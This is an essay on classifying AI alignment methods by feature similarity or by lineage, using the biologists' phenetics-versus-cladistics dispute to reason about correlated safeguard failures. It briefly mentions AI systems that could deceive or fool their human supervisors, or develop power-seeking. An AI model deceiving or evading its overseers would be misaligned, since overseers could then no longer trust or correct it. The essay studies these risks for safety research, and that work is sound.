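# Should alignment methods be classified by feature similarity or by lineage?

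## Alignment methods and the biologists' dispute over classification

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. Researchers have proposed many, and a number of the newer ones revise an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A feature-based classification groups methods by what they do or consist of, regardless of their history. A lineage-based classification groups them by the earlier method their designers started from. Biologists disagreed over much the same choice for animals and plants from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the distinctions they drew are useful for alignment methods too.

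The choice between classifying alignment methods by feature similarity and by lineage matters when researchers rely on several methods at once, though either would do for organizing a reading list. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) define a failure mode as a condition under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they hold that every alignment method has some. The common response is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can hold when another fails. Nuclear engineers use this approach, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both cited it in describing how they approach safety.

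How much protection this gives depends on whether the safeguards fail at the same time. Dung and Mai give the example of ten methods, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 0.1, so nine of the ten methods add no protection.

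Real cases presumably lie somewhere between, and there the estimated risk depends on how the methods are classified. Suppose the ten methods fall into two families of five. Members of a family always fail together, and the two families fail independently. The chance that everything fails is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The protection comes from the number of families, so someone who treated all ten methods as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred million.

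So a developer would like to know the families in advance. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to this question, and they admit that it is uncertain by nature because it concerns how methods would behave in circumstances that have not yet come up. They still conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails under different conditions from the rest, even over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. To follow that advice, researchers need to guess which methods belong together before the failures happen. They could base the guess on similar features or on common descent.

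### The methods

In RLHF, people first judge a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those judgements so that it can score outputs nobody has looked at, and train the first model to score well. The case for its safety is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes that behaviour more probable. This depends on raters being able to recognise a good answer and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully, both of which Dung and Mai count among the method's strong assumptions. RLHF also makes a raw language model much more usable at moderate cost, which helps explain why Dung and Mai described it in 2025 as a default ingredient in many language-model pipelines.

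Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this arrangement, but an AI system supplies some or all of the judgements, guided by a set of written principles that its developers call a constitution. AI judgements are cheaper to collect in bulk, and developers hope they will also work for tasks too hard for human raters. The judging model and the model in training can even come from the same base model, a pretrained model that developers fine-tune to make others.

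Direct alignment algorithms keep the preference judgements and drop the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a group at Stanford published in 2023. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred by a judge. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline.

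All three run into trouble when the judge cannot tell which answer is better, and several proposals try to address this problem. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the side that wins. Proponents hope that arguing for a truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood, so each debater will expose the other's errors and leave the judge less to work out. Theorists have proved that, under idealised assumptions, some debate protocols favour the truth even against a much stronger opponent.

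In iterated amplification (in full, iterated distillation and amplification), a human supervisor breaks a hard task into easier pieces and hands them to weaker AI systems. Together they can do more than the human alone. Developers then train a new AI system to reproduce the team's work, replace the weaker systems with it, and repeat the process. The argument for safety is that every ability the final system has came from human supervision at some step.

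In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels examples, with some mistakes, and a more capable model trains on the labels. The hypothesis is that the strong model will outperform its supervisor, because it already has the relevant ability from pretraining and the labels only need to bring it out. Collin Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found the effect on some tasks but not on others. The effect grew when they added a training term that gave weight to the strong model's own predictions.

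The other two methods are further from RLHF. In representation engineering, researchers show a model material about a concept such as honesty, record the network's internal activity, and look for a direction in that activity that tracks the concept. They can then add or subtract that direction to change the model's behavior. A related technique, the circuit breaker, trains the model so that its internal representations break down when it starts to produce something harmful.

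Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a design for a system with no goals to pursue in the world. One part would form theories that explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with explicit uncertainty. In the long-term plan, developers would train both parts from scratch to approximate the probabilities that Bayes's rule prescribes. Bengio and colleagues argue that deception and power-seeking are less likely to develop if a system becomes more capable only at explanation. The design could also serve as a guardrail on another, agentic system.

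Dung and Mai study all of these except the direct alignment algorithms, and sort the seven into four categories. RLHF and RLAIF come under learning from feedback. Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalisation come under scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. Representation engineering counts as an interpretability-based intervention, and Scientist AI as safety by design. This is a sensible classification by features.

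But a few pages later the same authors ask which methods a developer could combine in today's standard training pipeline, and they group the methods differently. They now put weak-to-strong generalisation with RLHF, RLAIF and the interpretability methods, because all of them act on a model that got most of its abilities in pretraining. Debate and amplification go in a separate group because they assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in one process. The two groupings are compatible because they answer different questions, but "similar" has no fixed meaning until someone says which features count.

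Debate is also hard to classify. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, argued that it is a form of amplification because the contest between debaters also extends what the human can judge. Dung and Mai keep the two separate because in amplification the human personally divides up the task. Neither side has a fact wrong, but they disagree about which similarity should count, as taxonomists had for a century.

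### Three schools of classification

Before Darwin, naturalists grouped organisms by what they called natural affinity. After 1859 most came to accept that affinity resulted from common descent, but their working habits changed little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021), for the next hundred years specialists with long experience of a group simply judged which traits were significant and which histories were plausible. They agreed when the evidence was clear but had no procedure for settling disagreements when it wasn't.

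By the middle of the twentieth century, the established approach was evolutionary taxonomy, led by the zoologists George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr. They wanted classifications to reflect both descent and the amount of later change. A branch that had diverged and acquired a new way of life could form its own high-ranking group, even if it had evolved from within another group. Taxonomists used their trained judgement to decide how much change was enough.

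Two younger schools objected to that, for different reasons. Robert Sokal, a statistician, and Peter Sneath, a microbiologist, published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* in 1963. It became the founding text of phenetics, which groups organisms by overall similarity. Pheneticists doubted that anyone knew the ancestry of most organisms well enough to classify by it. They proposed to measure many traits, give each the same weight, and use a published algorithm to find the clusters, so that two taxonomists with the same data would reach the same answer whatever their seniority. Sneath also expected these groups to be the most predictive.

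Willi Hennig, a German entomologist, took the opposite view. His book was published in German in 1950 but drew little attention until a revised version appeared in English in 1966. Hennig held that relatedness should mean only recency of common ancestry. Every group above the species level should therefore be a clade, which consists of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Mayr mockingly called Hennig's followers "cladists", a name they happily kept, and their school is called cladistics.

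*How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees* (Kranke, 2024) compares two published diagrams that show how far apart the practices were. Gary Schnell's 1970 phenetic study of gulls and their relatives used 51 skeletal measurements and clustered the birds by how closely the measurements matched. Greg Spicer's 1985 cladistic study of fairy shrimps used only ten traits, but Spicer marked each as ancestral or new. Two of the nine species had a rounded appendage at the front of the head, and the other seven had a two-lobed one. Spicer took the two-lobed form to be older, so the newer rounded form was a reason to group the two species that shared it, but the two-lobed form was no reason to group the other seven.

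Both diagrams are branching trees, so a reader could easily mistake the gull diagram for a family tree, although it does not show ancestry.

### Lizard, crocodile and bird

Biologists repeatedly used the crocodile as an example in the dispute. It looks like a large lizard, but its closest living relatives are birds. Six traits are enough to show how the schools disagree.

| Trait | Lizard | Crocodile | Living bird |
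|---|---|---|---|
| Scales over the whole body | yes | yes | no (feet and legs only) |
| Cold blood | yes | yes | no |
| Walks on four legs | yes | yes | no |
| Teeth | yes | yes | no |
| Four-chambered heart | no | yes | yes |
| Gizzard (a muscular, grinding part of the stomach) | no | yes | yes |

A pheneticist counts the traits on which each pair of animals matches. Of the six traits, the crocodile and lizard match on four, the crocodile and bird on two, and the lizard and bird on none. The clustering method that Schnell applied to gulls joins the most similar pair first, then treats that pair as a single unit and averages its members' similarities to each remaining animal. Here the crocodile and lizard join first, at a similarity of 4/6. The bird then joins them at 1/6, the average of 2/6 and 0.

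A cladist wants to know which of these likenesses are new, and one way to find out is to compare the three animals with a more distant relative, such as a salamander. Salamanders have four walking legs, teeth and cold blood, so those traits are older than the lizard, the crocodile and the bird. Salamanders have no scales, but birds still have them on their feet, which suggests that the common ancestor of the three was scaly too. On this reading, the first four rows of the table list traits that lizards and crocodiles kept and birds lost or changed. Two animals can keep old traits without being close relatives. But the crocodile and the bird also share a four-chambered heart and a gizzard, which the salamander lacks, so these are derived traits, meaning that they appeared within the group.

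The cladist can check this using what biologists call parsimony, which means preferring the tree that needs the fewest changes. The four bird traits that dominated the pheneticist's count each arose once, on the way to birds, so they add four changes to every tree and don't affect which one is preferred. If crocodiles and birds are closest relatives, the heart and the gizzard also arose once each, for a total of six changes. On any other tree, each must have arisen twice, or arisen once and later disappeared, for a total of eight.

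(Six traits picked to make a point would not settle a real case. The kinship of crocodiles and birds rests on a great deal more than this.)

The example illustrates several terms that alignment researchers could use. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. The common ancestor of crocodiles and birds forms a clade with everything descended from it, and lizards are outside that clade. The everyday group "reptiles" includes lizards and crocodiles but leaves out birds, although the common ancestor of lizards and crocodiles was also an ancestor of birds. Biologists call a group that includes an ancestor but only some of its descendants paraphyletic. Cladists refuse to recognise such groups, and they accept the consequence that birds are dinosaurs.

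Mayr accepted the same tree but classified the animals differently. He thought birds had acquired such a cluster of adaptations that they deserved a group equal in rank to the reptiles, while crocodiles, which had not, belonged with the lizards in a reptile "grade". Two of the three schools therefore put crocodiles with lizards, but for different reasons. Mayr gave genealogy less weight than the cladists did, while the pheneticists left it out altogether.

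Homology is likeness inherited from a common ancestor, while convergence is likeness that arose separately in different lineages. The four-chambered heart is a homology between crocodiles and birds but a convergence between birds and mice, because mammals evolved theirs separately. The scales, teeth and other traits that misled the pheneticist about the crocodile are homologies, but they evolved too early to show which of the three animals are most closely related. In other cases, the error is mistaking convergence for homology.

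Similar patterns occur in the history of alignment methods. DPO descends from RLHF but has no separate reward model, much as birds descend from toothed reptiles but have no teeth. A heading such as "methods that train a reward model" would include RLHF and the usual form of RLAIF but exclude DPO, which makes it a paraphyletic group. A cladist would reject the heading, though a pheneticist might accept it. Whether it is useful for judging risk depends on whether these methods' problems come from the reward model, which DPO lacks, or from the preference judgements, which DPO still uses.

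The analogy has limits. Biologists have to infer descent from traits, and critics of cladistics called this circular because cladists used traits to find the clades and then used the clades to interpret the traits. The designers of an alignment method usually write down what they started from. But they can also borrow parts or ideas from any lineage. Such borrowing is rare among vertebrates but routine in engineering, and it makes a strict tree of methods harder to draw than a tree of reptiles.

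### How the dispute ended

The cladists prevailed on the narrow question of which groups deserve names. Biologists who name a group above the species level today nearly always mean a clade, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the explanatory power of naming only clades. A clade has a history of its own. "Flying land vertebrates" (birds plus bats) have no such history, and no single past event explains what they share. Paraphyletic groups come a little closer because their members do have a common ancestor, but they share their branch of the tree with other descendants of that ancestor.

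In a 1988 book with a chapter called "Systematists at War", the philosopher David Hull described the schools as rival lineages of ideas and concluded that cladistics had won. Beckett Sterner and Scott Lidgard objected to this account in 2018. They looked more at taxonomists' daily work than at what the leading theorists wrote about one another, and found that phenetic and cladistic analyses shared many computational steps. Methods improved, in a phrase of theirs that Kranke quotes, through "positive sharing of ideas between otherwise polarized social groups". The publication record offers good evidence of this. Sokal, a founder of phenetics, co-wrote a numerical method for working out branching order in 1965, only two years after the school's founding text. A few years later, James Farris and colleagues turned Hennig's rules, which Hennig had stated without mathematics, into algorithms. If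 two schools borrow from each other in this way, it is hard to treat them as separate lineages of which only one can survive.

Kranke goes further and argues that molecular phylogenetics, the field that now draws biology's family trees, arose independently of the dispute. It works from protein and gene sequences and began in the 1960s among people with other interests. Margaret Dayhoff, a physical chemist, and Richard Eck published the first computer-generated tree of this kind in 1966. Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash, both biochemists, followed in 1967, as did Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Anthony Edwards with a tree of human populations. None of them had trained in taxonomy, and most did not know about the taxonomists' dispute. When automated sequencing made molecular data plentiful, taxonomists adopted the new methods, and the dispute became much less relevant.

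Biologists kept tools from both camps after the change. Molecular phylogenetics textbooks now present essentially the same averaging method that joined crocodile to lizard above, but as a way of estimating ancestry. Similarity is a fair guide to how recently two lineages split when their genes change at a roughly constant rate, but the method tends to give the wrong tree when rates differ. Biologists also still use parsimony, the cladists' method, though many now prefer statistical methods that start from an explicit model of how sequences change. For these reasons, Kranke thinks it is a mistake to say that either the cladists or the pheneticists won.

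This conflicts less with the encyclopedia's verdict than it may seem to, because cladists won the argument over what to name, but no one side won the argument over how to analyse the data. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein has suggested that the naming hardly mattered by then. He claims to belong to an "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much school", whose members base their inferences on the tree itself and leave classification to others. Alignment researchers could do the same by recording which method came from which, keeping a separate table of features, and consulting whichever one answers the question at hand. But they would still have to decide which to trust when the two put a method in different families, and that decision has consequences when the methods are safeguards.

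The constant-rate condition is the part of this history most relevant to alignment. Overall similarity is a good guide to shared descent when lineages change at a steady rate, but a bad one when a lineage changes in a burst, as birds did. Nothing makes alignment methods change at a steady rate. A designer can replace half of a method in one paper and then leave it alone for years, so there is little reason to expect a feature table and a family tree of methods to agree.

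### What a classification is for

People want at least three things from a classification, and much of the biologists' quarrel makes more sense once these are apart.

One use of a classification is finding things. A field guide's section on small brown birds is useful even if the birds in it are not close relatives, and a heading for methods that work without human raters helps an engineer who needs one. Headings for this purpose should be stable and easy to apply, but they do not have to reflect any deeper relationship among the things they group.

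A classification can also help predict traits that nobody has checked yet. Mammals all have hair, three small bones in the middle ear, and mammary glands, so a zoologist who finds a new animal with the hair and the ear bones can expect the glands before looking. In alignment, the unchecked trait of most interest is a failure mode. If RLHF fails under some condition, a developer needs to know which other methods to expect to fail under it.

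Lineage also helps explain why things are alike. Humans and elephants both have mammary glands because they inherited them from a common ancestor, and the similarity needs no further explanation. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, so we have to explain how the demands of flight led to wings in each.

The schools ranked these uses differently. Pheneticists cared most about prediction and general usefulness, and were willing to leave explaining likeness to a separate study of ancestry. Cladists put explanation first, though Farris later argued that clades are also the most efficient way to store information about traits. Mayr and Walter Bock defended a mixed system because they thought a classification should convey both descent and how far each branch had changed. Much of the dispute was among people who agreed on the facts about crocodiles but wanted to use the word "reptile" for different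 purposes.

A developer stacking safeguards needs prediction most, since the safeguards have to hold for AI systems that do not exist yet and the record of past failures is short. Explanation matters once the developer tries to repair something. Suppose RLHF and RLAIF fail under the same condition. If the cause is the reward model that RLAIF inherited, switching to DPO might remove the problem. But if the cause is the preference judgements, DPO has inherited them too, and the developer will have to look for a safeguard in another family.

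## The case for classifying methods by their features

Suppose two research teams independently arrive at the same training procedure, one by simplifying RLHF and the other by starting from a result in game theory. If they use the same data and base model, their models will be equivalent, apart from chance variation, and will have the same weaknesses. A developer who hopes to use one procedure as a backup for the other only needs to know that the two are identical, and their separate histories might wrongly suggest that their weaknesses differ.

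The case for features generalises from this example. A method fails because of how it works. For example, the judges may miss an error, or the reward model may give high scores to answers nobody wants. A method's history has no separate effect on the result, because training computes the same updates from a formula no matter who derived it. If lineage predicts shared failures at all, it must be because related methods tend to share parts, which researchers can examine directly. On this view, someone with a complete description of a method would not need its history to predict how it fails.

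Sneath, the co-founder of phenetics, made a parallel argument for biology. He pointed out that most sciences keep one general-purpose classification based on overall resemblance and add others for special purposes. He thought a general-purpose classification should allow as many predictions as possible about the members of its groups, and he expected phenetic groups to do this best. Animals that match on two hundred traits will probably match on the next one a zoologist checks, whereas animals with a common ancestor may have changed a great deal since. Sneath also held that clades are no use for general taxonomy when they differ too much from phenetic groups, which would seem to rule out grouping crocodiles with birds.

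Sneath also argued that phenetic (feature-based) classifications can be verified, whereas nobody can compare a family tree with the actual history. This argument is weaker for alignment methods, because their designers usually name a starting point, but it still has some force. Designers have to publish the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and the training steps so that others can reproduce a method, but their list of influences can be vague or too generous, and it may omit ideas they absorbed without noticing.

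Developers already choose methods by function. They want to know whether a method needs human raters and whether they can apply it to an existing model. They can look up both in a feature table, whereas a family tree would include this information only incidentally.

### How the field sorts its methods

Surveys of alignment mostly classify by features already. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into forward alignment, which trains systems to meet a set of requirements, and backward alignment, which checks the trained systems and governs their use. Forward alignment consists of learning from feedback, which includes RLHF, and learning under distribution shift, which aims to keep a system aligned on inputs unlike those in training. Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance, and what people learn from these changes the requirements for the next round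 of training. Dung and Mai use the same division to limit their scope to forward methods. Reis and La Cava (2026) classify by a different feature, separating behavioural methods from representational ones.

Ji and colleagues required each of their headings to correspond to a practice at some stage of a system's life, point to specific research directions, and accommodate recent work. They also meant the headings to improve on an older distinction between outer alignment (whether the designers specified the right goal) and inner alignment (whether the system's behaviour reflects the goal they specified). Critics had complained that people understood those terms differently. The new headings are easier to apply, but they describe kinds of work, such as "learning from feedback", rather than things that can go wrong, as the older terms did. They can therefore separate two methods that go wrong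 together.

In red teaming, for example, testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Ji and colleagues classify this under assurance. They classify adversarial training, which trains the model on such inputs, under distribution shift, though they note that red teaming is a key component of adversarial training. A developer who used both could count them as two safeguards, one from each half of the scheme. But if the search misses some kind of attack, neither the training nor the test will cover it.

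The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey, sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the top-level division used to be between control and understanding, but is now between black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box work, which looks at its internals. The agendas are also "less charisma-based and more about solution type" than the year before. These changes move the classification towards features, and probably away from lineage, since researchers who gather around one prominent person tend to develop that person's ideas.

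The move to classifying by features is incomplete. The reviewers say an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are tight programmes, such as Anthropic's work on circuits inside neural networks. Others are huge and have no leader, such as "iterative alignment", which includes most ordinary training on a model's outputs. The reviewers let the same work appear in several places and expect to revise the scheme in coming years.

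They also asked an AI model to update the taxonomy from the bottom up, starting from the papers, but "the results weren't very good". An attempt at automated clustering didn't work very well either. So they drafted the agendas from experience, then split and merged them as they read. This is feature-based classification, but pheneticists would have disliked the procedure because it relies on trained judgement.

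An earlier attempt at clustering was more successful, at least by its own standards. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) clustered articles from a preprint server and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. A language model converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers that represent its content, and a standard algorithm sorted the articles into five clusters. The researchers labelled these agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

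They chose the labels partly by looking at who wrote the articles. The calculation hadn't used authors' names, but different researchers tended to dominate different clusters. The pattern was loose, since Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters. The map also partly reflected publication dates. A procedure that used only the text had therefore picked up some information about people and periods, roughly as one would expect if researchers write like their teachers and collaborators. This is encouraging for estimating lineage from features, but it also suggests that the two are hard to keep apart.

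A different input gives a different map. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) grouped terms that appear together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed papers, and found four clusters. The largest is about trust, accountability and safety assurance. The others cover the safe control of agents in uncertain environments, machine-learning techniques such as support vector machines, and cybersecurity. The first map also has a region for agents acting in an environment, but it has one for the foundations of alignment and none for cybersecurity. Both maps are based on vocabulary, and two papers can describe the same mechanism in different words, so clusters of articles are at best indirect evidence about which methods work alike.

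The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's second classification, *Orthodox Problems* (2025), comes closer to what a developer needs. It lists 13 problems that some researchers regard as central and records the reviewers' guess about which agendas would help with each if they succeeded. Twenty-nine agendas address the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Twenty-six address the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors, and none addresses the problem that the plans needed for safety may be too complex for people to understand. This helps identify neglected problems, but it groups methods by what they would fix if they worked. Twenty-six methods aimed at the same problem give little protection if they all stop working under the same condition.

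### What a feature table can find

The best argument for classifying by features may be that it can reveal relationships nobody knew about. The most ambitious recent example comes from representation learning, the part of machine learning that turns raw data into a useful internal form. *I-Con* (Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues, 2025) showed that more than 20 methods minimise the same quantity.

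The idea is that each method defines, in two ways, which data points count as neighbours. For a data point i, the supervisory distribution p(j|i) gives the probability of picking j as its neighbour according to the data. The learned distribution q(j|i) gives the same probability according to the representation in training. The loss adds up, over all pairs of points,

p(j|i) × log[ p(j|i) / q(j|i) ],

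which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. Training usually leaves p fixed and adjusts q to match it.

Different choices of p and q give different methods. In SimCLR, a 2020 method for learning from unlabelled images, two altered copies of one picture are neighbours under p, and q depends on how close the network places them. In k-means, a clustering method from 1967, p depends on how close two points are in the original data, and q on whether they belong to the same cluster. Alshammari and colleagues arrange the methods in a table, with a column for each choice of p and a row for each choice of q. A family tree would be unlikely to place SimCLR near the oldest method in the table, principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson published in 1901.

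Some cells had no known method. According to *“Periodic table of machine learning” could fuel AI discovery*, from MIT News, the team treats these gaps as predictions of algorithms that should exist. They filled one by combining the pairs of altered images from contrastive learning (the family that includes SimCLR) with the cluster memberships from k-means. They tested the new method by having it sort pictures without labels from ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories. The score is the percentage of pictures placed in the right category, after pairing clusters with categories using whichever matching gives the highest score. Networks of three sizes supplied the image features.

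| Method | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 51.84 | 52.26 | 53.36 |
| TEMI (previous best) | 56.84 | 58.62 | not reported |
| New method, before refinements | 55.51 | 63.03 | 65.70 |
| New method, refined | 57.8 | 64.75 | 67.52 |

The headline claim is an 8% improvement, and the text reports gains over TEMI of 4.5 points on the medium network and 7.8 points on the large one. These figures do not match the scores, which show a gain of about 6 points on the medium network and 1 point on the small one, and include no TEMI score for the large network. Before the refinements, the new method was slightly worse than TEMI on the small network. The table correctly predicted that a method could exist, and the method turned out to be good, but the table did not indicate how good it would be.

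One of the refinements is more relevant to shared failures. Contrastive learning picks random images as examples of non-neighbours, and it has a known fault: some of these images belong to the same category as the image they are compared with. An existing repair changed q in a way that was hard to use in other methods. Alshammari and colleagues moved the repair to p, by giving every point a small chance of being a neighbour, and applied it to clustering. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points on the three networks. Classifying methods by features thus helped them carry a repair from one family of methods to another. However, they had built the new method from contrastive learning's image pairs, so someone who knew its lineage might have guessed that it had the same fault.

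A smaller example comes from alignment, where researchers have proposed many variants of DPO and claimed that most of them outperform it. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) scored ten of these methods on seven components and found a resemblance between SimPO and ORPO that earlier researchers had missed. SimPO explicitly uses length normalisation, which divides an answer's log-probability by its length so that longer answers gain no advantage. ORPO, an earlier variant, looks quite different because it compares the odds of two answers. Zhao and colleagues rewrote ORPO's loss and showed that, under an assumption about which answer the model already favours, it approximates a form of DPO with length normalisation and no reference model.

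They then tested the components, judged four of the seven effective, and combined three in a new method. It raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.92% to 51.66% on a standard benchmark that corrects for answer length. This is a strong result for the feature view, since it came from treating published methods as collections of parts and ignoring their designers' explanations. However, the ORPO example weakens the premise that a method's features can always be read directly from its published formula. The length normalisation was in ORPO's formula, but readers needed a derivation to see it.

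### Which features to count

The same data can be used to test whether overall similarity gives stable groups. The scores that Zhao and colleagues gave to DPO, SimPO and ORPO are listed below, with the components described in plainer words.

| Component | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects for answer length | no | yes | yes |
| Curve that turns the gap between answers into a penalty | logistic | logistic | logistic |
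| Margin by which the preferred answer must win | no | yes | no |
| Reference model | frozen copy | none | none |
| Adjusts the training signal to the context | no | no | implicitly |
| Filters the training answers by rejection sampling | no | no | no |
| Extra term for imitating good answers | no | no | yes |

A pheneticist would count the components on which two methods match. SimPO matches both DPO and ORPO on four components, so it is equally close to each. DPO and ORPO match on three.

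Small changes in scoring break the tie. ORPO adjusts the training signal only "implicitly", and if that were scored as "no", SimPO and ORPO would match on five components, so SimPO would be grouped with ORPO. But Zhao and colleagues argue that SimPO's margin functions as a reference model. If the margin and the reference model were combined into one row, with SimPO scored as having its own kind of reference, SimPO would match DPO on four of six components and ORPO on three, so it would be grouped with DPO. Making both changes restores the tie.

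All of these scorings are defensible, but they lead to different families. Sokal and Sneath addressed this problem for organisms. According to Sterner (2014) in *Well-Structured Biology*, they regarded the traits a taxonomist measures as a sample from a much larger population of traits, ultimately contained in the genome. They expected a classification to stabilize as taxonomists added traits, just as a poll's estimate becomes steadier as it samples more voters. The initial choice of traits would then matter little, as long as no trait followed logically from another.

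Alignment methods have no equivalent of a genome, a full set of features from which a list of seven or seventy components could be a sample. Researchers write the list, and they can always divide one component into three or merge three into one. Adding features helps only if there is some reason to think the additions are representative.

Counting every possible feature to avoid choosing among them makes the problem worse, as Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969. His result implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans, so it is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

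Four methods, RLHF, RLAIF, DPO and Scientist AI, are enough to show why. If every possible set of these methods counts as a property, the set containing only RLHF and DPO is a property that those two have and the other two lack. Each method is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets, including the empty one. For each of two very different pairs of methods, the table lists the sets that contain both members.

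| Sets with both RLHF and RLAIF | Sets with both RLHF and Scientist AI |
|---|---|
| RLHF, RLAIF | RLHF, Scientist AI |
| RLHF, RLAIF, DPO | RLHF, Scientist AI, DPO |
| RLHF, RLAIF, Scientist AI | RLHF, Scientist AI, RLAIF |
| all four | all four |

Each pair shares exactly four properties. RLHF has as much in common with Scientist AI as it has with its own close variant.

The general proof uses the same count. Given n distinct objects, a set that contains a particular pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so 2ⁿ⁻² sets contain that pair. This number is the same for every pair. By the same reasoning, there are 2ⁿ⁻² properties that neither object has, so any two objects agree on exactly half of the 2ⁿ properties and differ on the rest.

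A natural objection is that most of these sets are silly, because nobody designing a safeguard cares whether a method is either RLHF or Scientist AI. I think almost everyone would agree, but anyone who raises this objection accepts that some properties matter more than others.

If we count only the features that matter instead of every feature, any similarity between RLHF and RLAIF comes from our choice of which features to count.

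### Weighting features by cause

Defenders of the feature view can accept this and reply that the choice need not be arbitrary. Since the aim is to predict failures, researchers should weight each feature by how much it contributes to them. They would give a lot of weight to the source of a method's judgements and none to the wording of its paper. This is a good reply, and engineers do the same when they check whether two backup pumps share a power supply.

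Weighting features by their relevance to a failure mode means giving up Sneath's hope of one general-purpose classification, because each failure mode needs different weights and so produces different families. For example, DPO belongs with RLHF if the failure comes from the preference judgements, but not if it comes from the reward model.

Learning the weights before the failures happen is harder. Theory is one source, but the DPO variants give reason for caution. IPO, a variant with a different penalty curve, makes weaker assumptions about human preferences than DPO does. But when Zhao and colleagues tuned both methods separately, DPO still performed better on their benchmark.

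Researchers can also estimate a feature's weight by adding or removing one component and measuring the effect, but the effect can depend on the other components. SimPO's designers found that a margin helped their method, which has no reference model. When Zhao and colleagues later added a margin to DPO, which has one, performance fell steadily as the margin grew. A single weight for "uses a margin" would therefore be wrong for one method or the other. These experiments measured answer quality, but there is no obvious reason why weights for safety failures should be simpler.

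Past failures alone can't settle the matter either. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the ugly duckling problem as the same type as a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to cover things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but the two descriptions give different predictions for emeralds examined later.

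Weights for alignment methods can have the same defect. Suppose all the recorded failures come from RLHF, which always combines preference judgements with a reward model. If one researcher blames the judgements and another blames the reward model, the record supports both equally. Their predictions differ only for methods that have one without the other. Running DPO, which uses preference judgements without a separate reward model, under the same conditions would help to separate the two explanations. Feature tables are most useful here because they show which comparison to make. But nobody can yet run the comparison for failures that appear only in systems more capable than today's.

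A developer in that position can still try several plausible sets of weights and look for safeguards that stay far apart under most of them. RLHF and Scientist AI do fairly well on this test, although they move closer together if the important feature is reliance on large-scale training. RLHF and DPO do badly, because they stay far apart only if the important feature is RLHF's separate reward model. However, the test covers only listed features, so it will miss a shared weakness that nobody has noticed.

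## The case for classifying methods by their lineage

A method's ancestry can suggest where to look for weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet, which a feature table can't list. If the ball joints on one 1969 Plymouth Valiant wear out early, the owner of another should expect the same trouble, even without knowing what ball joints do. The factory built both cars from the same plans, so they share flaws that no handbook lists.

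Lineage matters for alignment methods because designers usually take a method that works, change the part they want to improve, and keep the rest. They keep code, default settings and data, along with assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, a designer who replaces the human raters in RLHF with an AI judge may never ask whether a single score can represent what people want, because RLHF already assumed it could. If such an assumption turns out to be false, the method's relatives are the obvious places to look for the same mistake.

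Nobody has a complete description of an alignment method. Researchers list the features they have thought about, but designers who build on a method also copy features that are not on the list. The method's history is therefore useful, even though someone with a complete description may well not need it.

### Kinds held together by copying

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (2021, first published in 1999) explains when it is safe to generalise from one thing to others of its kind. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether knows it for every sample, because they all have the same structure. Millikan calls ether an eternal kind because the place and date of a sample make no difference. A zoologist who counts the chromosomes of one leopard frog can expect the same number in the next, because the frogs carry copies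 of the same genes. Leopard frogs are a historical kind, and so are Valiant cars, another of Millikan's examples. Members of a historical kind are alike because something copied them from one another or from a common model, or because they took shape in the same continuing environment.

The name "jade" covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which share many properties, but for different reasons. Jade therefore has neither sort of unity, and someone who tests nephrite and applies the result to jadeite may be right, but only by luck.

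Millikan makes a similar argument about things that do the same job. Natural selection favoured sight both in animals with lens eyes and in animals with compound eyes, but that gives no reason to expect the two kinds of eye to be alike in other ways. A heading such as "scalable oversight" also groups methods by their job. By this argument, we shouldn't expect debate and weak-to-strong generalisation to fail together just because both help people supervise hard tasks.

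Classifying methods by function helps find failures that come from the task itself, just as eyes of different designs all fail in the dark. It is much less useful for finding failures that come from a method's design, which spread when later methods copy that design.

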